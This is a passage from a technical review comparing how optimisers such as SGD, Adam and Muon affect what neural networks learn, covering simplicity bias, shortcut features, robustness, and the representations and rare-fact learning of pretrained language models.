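The appendix gives no baseline for variation between seeds, such as a comparison of two Adam runs that start from the same network but see the batches in different orders. The result of 28 out of 28 is therefore weak evidence, because two labellings of 1,024 images count as different if they differ on one image, and two Adam runs would probably differ by at least that much. A baseline is also needed to tell whether a difference of 90 labels, or 30, is far more than two such runs would produce or about the same.

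The closest thing to a baseline is an experiment that used only Adam, on small Sudoku puzzles made of images from four classes. When a fifth of the puzzles revealed one cell, two of eight runs learned the classes. The other six satisfied every rule on the training puzzles but labelled only between 5% and 54% of the images correctly. The runs differed in both training images and seeds, but they show how widely results can vary with a single optimiser on this kind of task.

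SGD and Adam also made many of the same mistakes. On average, SGD mislabelled about 109 of the 1,024 training images and Adam about 79. If they disagreed on 90, they must have both mislabelled roughly 50 images, compared with about 8 if their errors were independent. The photographs themselves evidently led both optimisers to the same wrong labels.

The size of any optimiser effect here depends on how ambiguous the task is, and Gao and Jiang deliberately made the task ambiguous. When they gave the same initial networks the true label of every image, all 32 learned every training label, which left no choice between labellings. Networks trained that way can still differ on new images, but Gao and Jiang did not compare optimisers under full supervision in this experiment. They also used only two classes, about a thousand images and a network that had already learned useful features, so their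 results don't directly estimate the effect in large models trained from scratch.

### Measuring optimisers against repeated runs

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) provide the missing kind of baseline on a different task. They trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) for stocks in the S&P 500. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination, and trained each one 13 times with different seeds. Most combinations had statistically indistinguishable average test errors.

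They then measured the typical distance between two models' predictions on the same 564,795 test cases. The table compares the distance between two runs of the same optimiser with the distance between runs of different optimisers.

| Architecture | Adam and Adam | Muon and Muon | Adam and Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 |
| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 |
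| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 |

For the first three architectures, changing the optimiser moved the predictions 22% to 35% further than the larger of the two distances between repeated runs. For the transformer, the difference was 8%, within the margin of error.

Cortesi and colleagues also trained every architecture with all three optimisers from three shared sets of initial weights, with the same data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models trained with two different optimisers ended up 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as repeated runs of either optimiser. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it, so the models were about equally accurate but made different errors. When the researchers used the forecasts to choose stocks, the amount of trading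 varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns.

This is stronger evidence than a count of differing labels, because it shows that the effect is larger than the variation between seeds. It does not isolate the effect of geometry, since each optimiser had its own learning rate and weight decay. Stock volatility is also hard to predict from past prices, and a simple linear model had a lower error than any of the networks. With a signal this weak, equally accurate models can disagree more than usual.

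Changing the optimiser moved the predictions further than repeating the run in all of the 12 controlled comparisons except Adam against Muon on the transformer. That architecture and pair of optimisers matter most for current language models, although the networks and data here were very different from those used for such models.

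## Order of learning, shortcuts and shared structure

Gao and Jiang designed their preconditioners to change the order of learning, but ordinary optimisers also affect which patterns a network learns first. Networks trained with gradient descent tend to learn the strongest or simplest pattern first and others later or not at all. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and Muon and Adam have less of it. Whether the bias helps depends on whether the strongest pattern is the one the developer wants the network to learn.

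### Two components of different strength

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by another. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but it learns differently because the gradient for each layer depends on the current weights of the other. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the relation between inputs and targets splits into separate components, like the channels of a gradient matrix, each with a strength s. If the weights also start small and in line with these components, the network learns each component by adjusting two numbers, u in the first layer and v in the second, whose product p = uv has to grow from almost zero to s.

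With tiny steps on the squared loss, gradient descent changes u at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv). If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and the product follows

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. While p is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so the time it needs is roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose u and v both start at 0.01. A component with s = 4 reaches half its strength at t = 1.3 and 99% of it at t = 1.9. At that moment a component with s = 1 has reached only 0.4% of its strength, and it doesn't get halfway until t = 4.6.

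Dragutinović and colleagues show that Spectral GD, the simplified Muon without momentum, does not learn in this order. Orthogonalisation sets every non-zero channel of each layer's gradient to strength one, so u and v both grow at rate 1, whatever s is, until their product p reaches s. From a start near zero, p = t², so the time to learn a component is proportional to √s. Both components grow together, but the weaker one, with s = 1, is complete at t = 1, and the one with s = 4 at t = 2.

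The two time scales are not comparable because each rule has its own learning rate. The table therefore compares the rules at matched loss, giving the two products (strong, weak) at four loss values. The loss is half the sum of the squared gaps between each product and its target.

| Loss | Gradient descent | Spectral GD |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 (start) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4.5 | 1.17, 0.001 | 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.91, 0.004 | 3, 1 |
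| 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |

At a loss of 0.5, one network has learned almost all of the strong component and none of the weak one, while the other has learned all of the weak one and three quarters of the strong one. At zero loss they compute the same function, so in this problem the order matters only if training stops early. The order can have a permanent effect when either of two patterns is enough to fit the data, because once a network has fitted the data with one, little gradient remains for learning the other.

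After learning the first component and before learning the second, gradient descent slows down near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss can still fall. The weights for the weak component are close to zero there, and each is a factor in the other's gradient, so both gradients are tiny. Orthogonalisation enlarges them, so Spectral GD does not slow down, which accounts for much of its speed. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, also find that Muon avoids the delay. Adam is harder to analyse because it rescales each weight separately. But sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, follows the same equations as Spectral GD on a diagonal network, which suggests that Adam loses much of the simplicity bias too.

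### Attention heads

Dragutinović and colleagues extend the result to linear attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in transformers. In their task, each sequence pairs input vectors x with outputs w·x, where w differs between sequences. The model has to infer w from these pairs and apply it to a final input. It has one layer with several heads, each of which multiplies three adjustable parts called the query, key and value. In the solution they analyse, each head learns to handle one direction in which the inputs vary.

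Under gradient descent, each of a head's three parts grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at a small size ε, a head for a direction with variance λ stays almost inactive for about 1/(λ²ε). With ε = 0.01, that is about 6 for a variance of 4 and 100 for a variance of 1, so the heads become active one by one. Under Spectral GD, all the heads grow at the same rate from the start. With long sequences, they finish in times proportional to λ^(−1/3), which gives relative times of 0.63 and 1 for the same two variances.

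The theorem assumes that the starting weights line up with these directions and that there are as many heads as directions. In a simulation with 20 heads and only two directions, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task required, while the spectral rule activated all 20.

### Small batches restore part of the order

These theorems describe training on the whole dataset at every step. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that the noise of small batches brings back some of the ordering. Each channel of the orthogonalised gradient keeps only its sign, and when the gradient is noisy, the average sign depends on how large the true gradient is relative to the noise. Suppose two channels have true gradients of 4 and 1. Without noise, both become +1. If each batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10, the first channel is positive 66% of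 the time and the second 54%, so their average signs are 0.31 and 0.08. The stronger channel then moves almost four times as fast, nearly the same ratio as in plain gradient descent.

Jacobs and Burkholz derive the resulting equation for a two-layer linear network with strong noise:

dp/dt = √p (s − p)

For the same two components, this rule has learned 82% of the weak one by the time it has learned 99% of the strong one, compared with 0.4% for gradient descent. The rule still learns the strong component first, but with only a short lead. The lead grows with the number of layers.

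Noise can also change the final solution. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer diagonal network on a task whose true solution has five non-zero coefficients. With full batches, sign descent reached a low training loss but spread its weight over many coefficients and generalised badly. Sign descent recovered the sparse solution when they used small batches or added noise to the full-batch gradient.

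The evidence from larger models is weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz trained an image transformer and a 162-million-parameter language model with Muon at several batch sizes, and measured the effective rank of their weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Smaller batches gave lower ranks in both models. In the language model, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size. These differences are larger than the variation between runs, but they are small, and models that differ in rank may still behave the same way.

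Some of the gap between the optimisers remains even with small batches. Dragutinović and colleagues found clear differences in networks trained on batches of 64 images and even of 14 examples.

### Digits with a tell-tale pixel

The first of these experiments added a shortcut feature to a standard set of handwritten digits. Every training image had one extra bright pixel, at a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by the digit's shape, by the pixel, or by both. Dragutinović and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each optimiser separately, then trained a small convolutional network for ten passes through the data. They tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

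The network trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer than the one trained with Muon. It was about as accurate on images without the pixel as on images with it until its accuracy without the pixel peaked, while the Muon network's two accuracies separated earlier. At the end of training, when the pixel and digit conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Training ten times as long did not reverse the SGD result.

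Both networks had still learned both features. A new linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could identify either the digit or the pixel perfectly, whichever optimiser had trained the network. The choice of optimiser therefore affected how much weight the output gave to each feature, but not whether the network represented it.

Dragutinović and colleagues did not compare the optimisers at matched loss. They report accuracy but not training loss for this task, so part of the gap may come from Muon being further along in training after the same number of steps. This difference in progress less easily explains the final preference or its stability in SGD's longer run.

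### A coloured patch, with the opposite result

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, obtained the opposite result with a similar design. The task was to distinguish images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. Every 0 had a red 2 × 2 pixel patch in the top left corner, and every 1 and 2 had a green one. They trained a two-layer network with either SGD or Adam to a training loss of 0.005, then swapped the patch colours in the test images. Accuracy on these images was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD.

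Because the training losses match, Adam's head start can't explain the gap of 19 points. The SGD network also learned a simpler decision rule, with predictions that agreed with a linear classifier's on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. The figures don't include a spread over random seeds, so it is unclear how much of the gap another pair of runs would reproduce.

Vasudeva and colleagues also analyse a simpler problem in which the inputs have two useful coordinates. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other, so the best boundary between them is bent. They prove that gradient descent learns a straight boundary because it turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, where the classes differ most. Sign descent moves both coordinates equally, which turns some units to 45 degrees and bends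 the boundary. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss. In simulations with a standard loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than gradient descent's. Training on batches of 50 made Adam's boundary less bent, as one would expect if noise restores part of the simplicity bias.

Both groups predict that gradient descent favours the stronger feature, but their results differ because their shortcuts differed in strength. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by gradually brightening the tell-tale pixel and recording the best accuracy each optimiser reached at each intensity on digits without the pixel. SGD did better with a faint pixel and Muon did better with a bright one. The pattern was the same when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, although in those tests they measured accuracy on images where the pixel and digit conflicted.

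The two-component example explains the reversal. At a loss of 0.5, gradient descent relies almost entirely on the digit if the digit has strength 4 and the pixel strength 1, and almost entirely on the pixel if the strengths are swapped. Spectral GD uses both features in either case, so it does worse than gradient descent when the pixel shortcut is weak and better when it is strong.

A 2 × 2 patch in a saturated colour is plausibly a stronger signal than one pixel, which would put the patch experiment at the bright-pixel end of this test. But nobody has varied the strength of the patch in the same way, and the two experiments also differ in architecture and number of classes. Using the best accuracy reached during training also matters, because a developer would need test images without the shortcut to know when to stop, and would therefore already have to know about the shortcut.

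### Shortcuts in harder datasets

Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the comparison on more realistic tasks. In one, each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always matches the label, while the digit matches it in 95% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of digit and vehicle the network classifies worst, was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Both networks were therefore usually wrong when the digit contradicted the photograph, and the one trained with Adam relied only slightly less on the shortcut. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the images, both scores were close to zero.

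Adam's advantage was clearer in what the hidden layers had learned. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on data in which digit and vehicle were unrelated, worst-group accuracy at the 95% setting rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. This suggests that a developer who knows about a shortcut can correct much of the problem after training with either optimiser, and more with Adam.

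The table gives average and worst-group accuracy for four common benchmarks. The shortcuts are the background in bird photos, a person's gender when classifying hair colour, negation words when classifying whether two sentences contradict each other, and mentions of demographic groups in online comments.

| Benchmark | SGD, average | Adam, average | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
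| Waterbirds (images) | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA (images) | 93.7 | 94.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 80.2 | 81.8 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments (text) | 73.0 | 83.7 | 43.7 | 69.6 |

Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better than SGD's, but on the two image datasets the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. On these datasets, they also tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Adam but took SGD's settings from earlier work. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was almost 11 points lower than Adam's, so SGD may have trained the language model less well overall. MultiNLI is the strongest case, with a gap of 13 points in the worst group and less than 2 on average.

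In a synthetic task, they compared the optimisers at the lowest training loss that both reached. The label depended on eight inputs together, and one other input, the shortcut, matched the label 90% of the time. Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. With PyTorch's default starting weights, the accuracies were 95.6% and 97.3%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on initialisation. The training curves also complicate the idea that optimisers differ only in the order of learning. Both networks learned the shortcut early, but the one trained with Adam then lost most of it as it learned the intended rule. This cannot happen in the linear model, where a component never shrinks once the network has learned it.

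### Structure shared between tasks

A bias towards simple solutions can also help a network learn a single solution for several tasks that are really the same. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a network that has seven input sources and seven output destinations, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way. The network has to turn each number into a fixed vector, which is the same for every source and destination. Each source and each destination has its own layer, and all share a hidden layer in the middle. Training covered only 14 of the 49 possible pairs of source and destination.

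SGD and Spectral GD both fitted the 14 training pairs, with what the paper calls "perfect convergence" of the training loss. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the 35 pairs not used in training, but the Spectral GD network did not. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs, while the Spectral GD network's hidden layer had a much higher rank. This is the clearest of the three experiments because the networks behave differently on new inputs despite both fitting the training data perfectly.

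The gradient for a set of hidden weights sums contributions from every pair that uses them, so weights that serve all 14 pairs receive a larger gradient than weights that serve only one. When the weights start small, gradient descent amplifies this difference enough that the shared solution fits the data before separate ones can develop. Orthogonalisation removes the advantage of a larger gradient, so the outcome depends on other factors, such as the random starting weights.

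A third task tested a small transformer on sequences that move round a circle of the numbers 1 to 8 by a fixed skip. A skip of 2 gives sequences such as 3, 5, 7, 1, and a skip of −2 gives sequences such as 3, 1, 7, 5. The researchers trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then measured its loss on −2. A model that has learned that each skip has a reverse should be able to predict the −2 sequences too.

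After 40,000 steps, the SGD model predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as the skip of 2, while the Muon model predicted it poorly. The paper plots loss curves for each skip but gives no final training loss. Both models learned the training skips, but the paper does not compare them at equal loss. The SGD model mainly used one head, while the Muon model used its heads more equally, as the theory of linear attention predicts.

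SGD still generalised and Muon still did not when the model had three or four heads per layer, or when the unseen skip was −1. Neither more weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon. Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen skip. AdamW did much better when the researchers made the heads and their weights start learning one after another, but only at some learning rates. This supports their explanation, because imposing a sequential order by hand produced part of the benefit that SGD gets without it.

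Other changes removed SGD's advantage. Neither optimiser generalised to the unseen skip when the model had layer normalisation, which keeps the size of the hidden activity steady, or the feed-forward layers that normally follow attention. Neither generalised when cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, replaced squared error, and SGD's training eventually became unstable. SGD also did worse with smaller heads. Nearly all language models use feed-forward layers, some form of normalisation and cross-entropy, so this experiment gives no direct reason to expect SGD to find shared structure in them.

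### Noise and corrupted inputs

Earlier work compared how well networks cope with damaged inputs. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained image classifiers on seven datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, a relative of Adam without momentum. Networks trained with the three optimisers had similar accuracy on clean test images. The researchers then added either random noise or small changes calculated to make the network fail to the images.

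SGD's networks were the most robust on all seven datasets. *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2024), a later summary, reports accuracy on perturbed images, averaged over the types of perturbation. On this measure, SGD's lead over Adam ranged from 3.5 percentage points on a set of house numbers to 16.4 on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects.

Their explanation resembles the one for the faint pixel. Photographs contain fine detail that hardly matters for classification, and removing much of it from the training images barely changed accuracy on normal test images. The training loss therefore only weakly constrains how a network responds to such detail. Gradient descent gives the detail little weight because the gradients for it are small, while sign-based rules increase small gradients. Noise in the coarsest detail affected all three kinds of network about equally,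 but their responses differed when the noise was in finer detail.

In a linear model, changing the input by a distance ε can change the output by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the weights. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the shortest weights that fit the data, so no other perfect fit is more robust to such changes. In the earlier example with one training input, gradient descent's solution (0.2, 0.4) has length 0.447, while sign descent's (⅓, ⅓) has length 0.471. For neural networks, Ma and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much a small change in the input can change the output. Networks trained with SGD had the lowest limit on every dataset. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their limit was only about 4% lower than that of networks trained with Adam, while robust accuracy differed by 10 points, so the limit explains only part of the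 difference.

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It compared models that performed equally well on data like their training data, then tested them on data from different settings. Models trained with non-adaptive optimisers such as SGD did better on 11 of 12 tasks. This conflicts with the benchmark results of Vasudeva and colleagues, which favour Adam, although the advantage is clear only on text.

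In a more recent comparison, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The networks trained with Muon were more accurate on corrupted images than those trained with Adam or SGD. Language models of 124 and 354 million parameters also did better on corrupted text when trained with Muon rather than Adam. The training budgets were equal, but the losses may not have been, so some of Muon's advantage may come from its networks having learned more in the same time. The paper also proves that Muon has a larger margin than Adam or gradient descent at the same training loss, but only in a one-layer classification problem.

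These results don't refute the earlier ones, which did not include Muon and used perturbations calculated to cause mistakes. But they show that a network can lose gradient descent's simplicity bias without becoming more fragile. Ruan and colleagues treat the higher effective rank of Muon's hidden activity as a sign of richer features that transfer well to new tasks, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues treat high rank in the routing task as a sign of memorisation. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* also reports higher ranks, and better accuracy on three-dimensional shapes, with Muon than with Adam. Rank alone is not a measure of quality, because a high rank helps when a task has many useful directions and hurts when it has few.

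### Choosing an optimiser for a large model

No optimiser is safer against shortcuts in general. SGD protects against a shortcut that is weaker than the intended pattern, while Adam and Muon make the network more likely to learn the intended pattern when the shortcut is stronger. A developer would have to know which shortcuts the data contain and how strong they are to choose between optimisers on these grounds. A developer who knew this would usually get more reliable results by changing the data or retraining the last layer.

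For language models, the choice of optimiser is also narrower than in most of these experiments. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language comparison because it does not train such models effectively, so in practice developers choose between Adam and Muon. Both lose much of gradient descent's simplicity bias in the simplified theory, and both failed on the unseen skip. The largest contrasts in the toy tasks are between SGD and the other optimisers, so they are little help in predicting what would change if a developer replaced AdamW with Muon.

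A toy task also has one shortcut and one intended pattern, and the experimenter knows which is which. A large text collection contains a huge number of patterns of varying strength, and the same optimiser could favour the intended pattern in one case and the shortcut in another. These effects might cancel out in an average score but still change the answers to particular questions. Weak patterns in text, such as rare facts, are also often valuable, and an update rule that learns strong patterns first would learn the weak ones last.

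The order of learning could still matter for language models, because their pretraining stops early. Two models with the same loss could be at different points in the order, like the two networks in the table at a loss of 0.5. Testing this requires models trained on the same text to the same loss, and questions that separate strong patterns from weak ones.

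## Language models pretrained with different optimisers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with six optimisers on the same web text. After early training, changing the optimiser shifted the loss by nearly the same amount on every batch of validation text. This is the strongest evidence that the optimiser makes little difference to what a language model learns. Other studies report that models trained with Muon and Adam form different representations, learn rare facts at different rates and differ in their robustness to typing errors, but most of these studies compare models whose losses also differ.

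### A nearly constant gap

Relative generalisation invariance holds between models A and B if, for any two validation tokens d and d′,

L_A(d) − L_A(d′) = L_B(d) − L_B(d′)

Here L_A(d) is −log of the probability that model A gives to token d after the preceding text. Rearranging gives L_A(d) − L_B(d) = L_A(d′) − L_B(d′), so the gap in loss between the models is the same on every token, and neither model has particular strengths relative to the other.

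Zhang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with each of six optimisers. Three rescale weights individually or in groups (Adam, Adam-mini and Lion), and three use the matrix structure (Muon, SOAP and Scion). All six runs started from the same weights and used the same batches for 10,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens. The researchers tuned each learning rate and used no weight decay. They then divided 21 million validation tokens into 20,480 batches of 1,024 and averaged the loss within each batch. When they plotted the Muon and Adam models' batch losses against each other, the points fell close to the line y = x − 0.07. In an appendix, they report an average gap of 0.040 at the same step, so it is less certain how large the shift is than that it is nearly uniform across batches.

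To score the agreement, they subtracted each model's mean loss and calculated the concordance correlation coefficient across batches:

r = 2 Cov(A, B) / (Var(A) + Var(B))

The score equals 1 only if the two sets of losses differ by a constant. After 2,000 steps, the score between Adam and each of the other five optimisers stayed above 0.95, even in the worst of ten random seeds. It also passed 0.95 with different learning rates, momentum, warm-up or weight decay, and when the two models started from different weights. Adam and Muon, the only optimisers compared at larger sizes, showed similar agreement at 0.7 and 4.5 billion parameters.

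The agreement also held under moderate changes of architecture, but not when the training data changed. When one model trained on web text and the other on academic papers or computer code, the score never reached 0.95, even when both used Adam. With C4, a different collection of web text, the score rose for a while and then fell.

The result also explains why the training curves of different optimisers have the same small bumps. From one step to the next, the training loss changes mostly because the new batch is easier or harder than the last. The change of batch affected the loss about 50 times as much as the weight update did.

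Meanwhile, the models' weights and hidden states diverged. Zhang and colleagues compared weights at matched validation loss using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At a loss of 3.588, the similarity to the weights of the model trained with Adam was 0.38 for Muon, 0.26 for SOAP and 0.13 for Shampoo. The models therefore made similar predictions on ordinary web text despite having quite different weights.

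### What a high agreement score allows

The gap in loss is steady across batches, but it must be an average of unequal gaps on individual tokens. A loss that is 0.07 lower means a probability 1.07 times as high, so if the gap were the same on every token, Muon's model would have to give 102% to a token that Adam's model gives 95%. The probabilities of all possible next tokens also add up to 1, so a model can raise some of them only by lowering others.

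These unequal gaps can be large even when the score is high. If the two models' losses have the same variance V, the variance of the gap between them is 2(1 − r)V. At r = 0.95, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.32 times that of the losses. The mean loss in these experiments was about 3.4. If the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 3, the gap would have a standard deviation of almost 1, which corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in probability. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on 5 million single tokens and again found high agreement, but such a score would still allow differences of this size.

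The score is high partly because tokens differ so much in difficulty. Any competent model predicts the last word of "the United States of America" well and a stranger's surname badly. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by training a model on each validation token separately. This lowered the loss on that token to about 0.001, and they concluded that very little of the loss is independent of the model.

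However, their test shows only that a model can memorise any token. If 1% of the people in a certain kind of sentence are called Tom, a model that predicts names as well as possible gives "Tom" a probability of 1% and has a loss of 4.6 whenever the name appears. Two models that have learned how often names occur will share that loss, whichever optimisers trained them. Much of the agreement may mean only that both are good models of the same text.

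Zhang and colleagues also reject the idea that the optimisers follow the same path at different speeds, for two reasons. The first is that the weights differ at matched loss, but this doesn't show that the predictions differ. The second is that the loss gap between Muon and Adam shrank from 0.138 at step 2,000 to 0.040 at step 10,000, but a difference in speed would also shrink the gap, because both loss curves flatten. In their figures, Muon reached about the same loss after 1,000 steps as Adam did after 1,500, and after 2,000 steps as Adam did after 2,800. On ordinary web text, then, the results fit the view that the optimiser mainly changes how fast a model learns.

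Their theorem adds little support. It proves exact invariance for gradient descent, sign descent and Spectral GD in a two-layer linear network, but it assumes that all components of the target are equally strong and that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Optimisers learn components in different orders only when the strengths differ, so these assumptions rule out this effect. They also mean that every rule learns some multiple of the target matrix and that all inputs of the same length have the same loss, so the differences that the theorem equates are all zero.

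### Text unlike the training data

The agreement also depends on the text used to test it. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on web text and measured their losses on other sources. The score stayed high on C4 but was lower on academic papers and code, though it generally rose there during training. Sequences of random tokens showed no clear agreement. The models in the main version of this test also differed in their attention layers, but a comparison of Adam with Muon at 0.7 billion parameters gave the same ordering of C4, papers and code.

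Similarly, two linear models that fit the training data perfectly agree on every training input but can disagree on an input that points in a new direction. Training on web text constrains a language model's predictions most tightly on web text and hardly at all on random tokens. Code and academic papers are in between, as are many user prompts. The near-constant gap on web text is therefore weaker evidence about how the models would behave in other settings.

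### Similar losses, different representations

In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) asked whether models with similar losses also have similar internal representations. They trained GPT-style models on educational web text and studied the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. They varied the width of these layers from one to eight times the size of the model's main hidden vector and measured how many directions the hidden activations used.

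They used two measures of this number. If pᵢ is the share of the activity's variance in the i-th independent direction, the soft rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) and the hard rank is 1/Σ pᵢ². When all the shares are equal, both ranks equal the number of directions. If one direction has half the variance and fifty others have 1% each, the soft rank is 14 and the hard rank is 3.9, because a dominant direction lowers the hard rank more.

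They then fitted a power law, rank ∝ widthᵝ, separately for common and rare tokens. The rare tokens make up 97.5% of the vocabulary but only a third of the text. For these tokens, in models of about 160 million parameters, β for the hard rank was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Doubling the width therefore raised the hard rank by about 36% with AdamW and doubled it with Muon. At 350 million parameters, the exponents were 0.39 and 1.13. Across three learning rates for each optimiser at the smaller size, Muon's lowest exponent (0.80) was still higher than AdamW's highest from a reliable fit (0.44).

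The models in these comparisons did not reach the same loss. At the standard width, the AdamW model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 34.3 and the Muon model's was 27.9, a difference in loss of 0.21. Jha and Reagen therefore trained a model with AdamW for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000 and compared it with one trained for 6,000 steps with Dion, a relative of Muon. Their version of Dion restricts each update to a sixteenth of the possible directions.

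The losses of the AdamW and Dion models differed by only 0.006 at the standard width and by at most 0.033 at the other widths. Across all tokens, β for the hard rank was 0.03 with AdamW and 0.50 with Dion; for rare tokens, it was 0.18 and 0.40, respectively. Models with nearly equal loss can therefore have different representations, although this comparison does not include Muon itself.

The design leaves some doubt about whether the optimiser caused the difference. The AdamW models were trained on twice as much text as the Dion models, and their exponent fell from 0.29 to 0.03 during the extra steps, which account for more than half of the final difference. The Dion runs also used Lion for the embeddings and the prediction layer. Jha and Reagen trained one model per setting, and a power law barely fits the longer AdamW runs, where the hard rank for rare tokens was 179, 185, 365 and 246 at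 one, two, four and eight times the basic width.

It is also unclear whether a higher rank makes a model better. In the widest AdamW model, the hard rank for rare tokens fell from 394 at step 4,000 to 246 at step 12,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. The size of the difference between AdamW and Muon also depends on where in the layer one measures the rank. In the 350-million-parameter models, the hard rank before the layer's nonlinear function was 28 with AdamW and 165 with Muon, nearly six times as high. After that function, which determines what the rest of the network receives, the ranks were 547 and 864. Jha and Reagen acknowledge that these ranks do not fully characterise how a model performs on tasks.

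### Rare facts

Factual questions provide a more direct test, because a user can check the model's answers. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about the birthdays, employers and other details of more than 200,000 invented people. A few of these people appeared very often in the training data, and most appeared rarely. The study measured how often the model got the first token of the answer right.

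With every optimiser, the model soon answered questions about the most common people almost perfectly. On rare people, it did badly with SGD and better with Adam, and it learned faster with Muon than with Adam, with less variation between runs. Most of Muon's advantage remained when the researchers used it only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content (the value and output matrices), but little remained when they used it only for the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends.

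Their explanation treats these layers as a memory that links a subject, such as a person's name and the word "birthday", to an answer. Suppose one matrix stores 1,000 facts, each with an input direction and an output direction at right angles to those of the other facts. At first, every answer has a probability of 0.1%. A gradient descent step raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to how often the fact appears. A Muon step raises all these scores by almost the same amount, because each fact behaves like a separate channel.

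For example, suppose 200 common facts make up 80% of the training text and 800 rare facts make up the other 20%, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one. If a single large gradient descent step raises the probability of each common answer to 99%, the rare answers only reach 0.2%. The average loss is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 6.19, or about 1.25. A Muon step that reaches the same loss gives every right answer a probability of about 29%.

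| Same loss of 1.25 | Common facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99% | 0.2% |
| Muon | 29% | 29% |

At matched loss, Muon does better on rare facts but worse on common ones. The same trade-off appears between strong and weak components, where gradient descent's simplicity bias favours the strong ones. In the theory, sign descent can behave like either Muon or gradient descent. It treats all facts equally if each uses its own weights, but Wang and colleagues prove that when facts share weights, the worst-learned fact can be learned much less well than the others. They use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam, so the theory does not establish how much worse than Muon real Adam would do.

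The biography experiment compared optimisers after equal numbers of steps, not at equal loss. It shows that Muon learns rare facts sooner, but not that an Adam model trained to the same loss would have learned fewer of them. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that pretraining with four-bit numbers slows the learning of rare facts, a related effect that does not involve changing the optimiser.

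### Typing errors and new tasks

Ruan and colleagues added typing errors to text by inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or by replacing them with characters from neighbouring keys. Language models trained with Muon had lower perplexity than those trained with Adam on all four kinds of error, at both model sizes (124 and 354 million parameters).

A model's perplexity on text with errors depends on both its robustness and its general quality. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.46 on clean text and 4.46 on text with errors, and another has 3.41 and 4.41. The second has a lower perplexity on both, but the errors raise each model's loss by 1, so neither is more robust. A fair test would compare the increase in loss or use models with the same loss on clean text, but Ruan and colleagues matched only the training budget.

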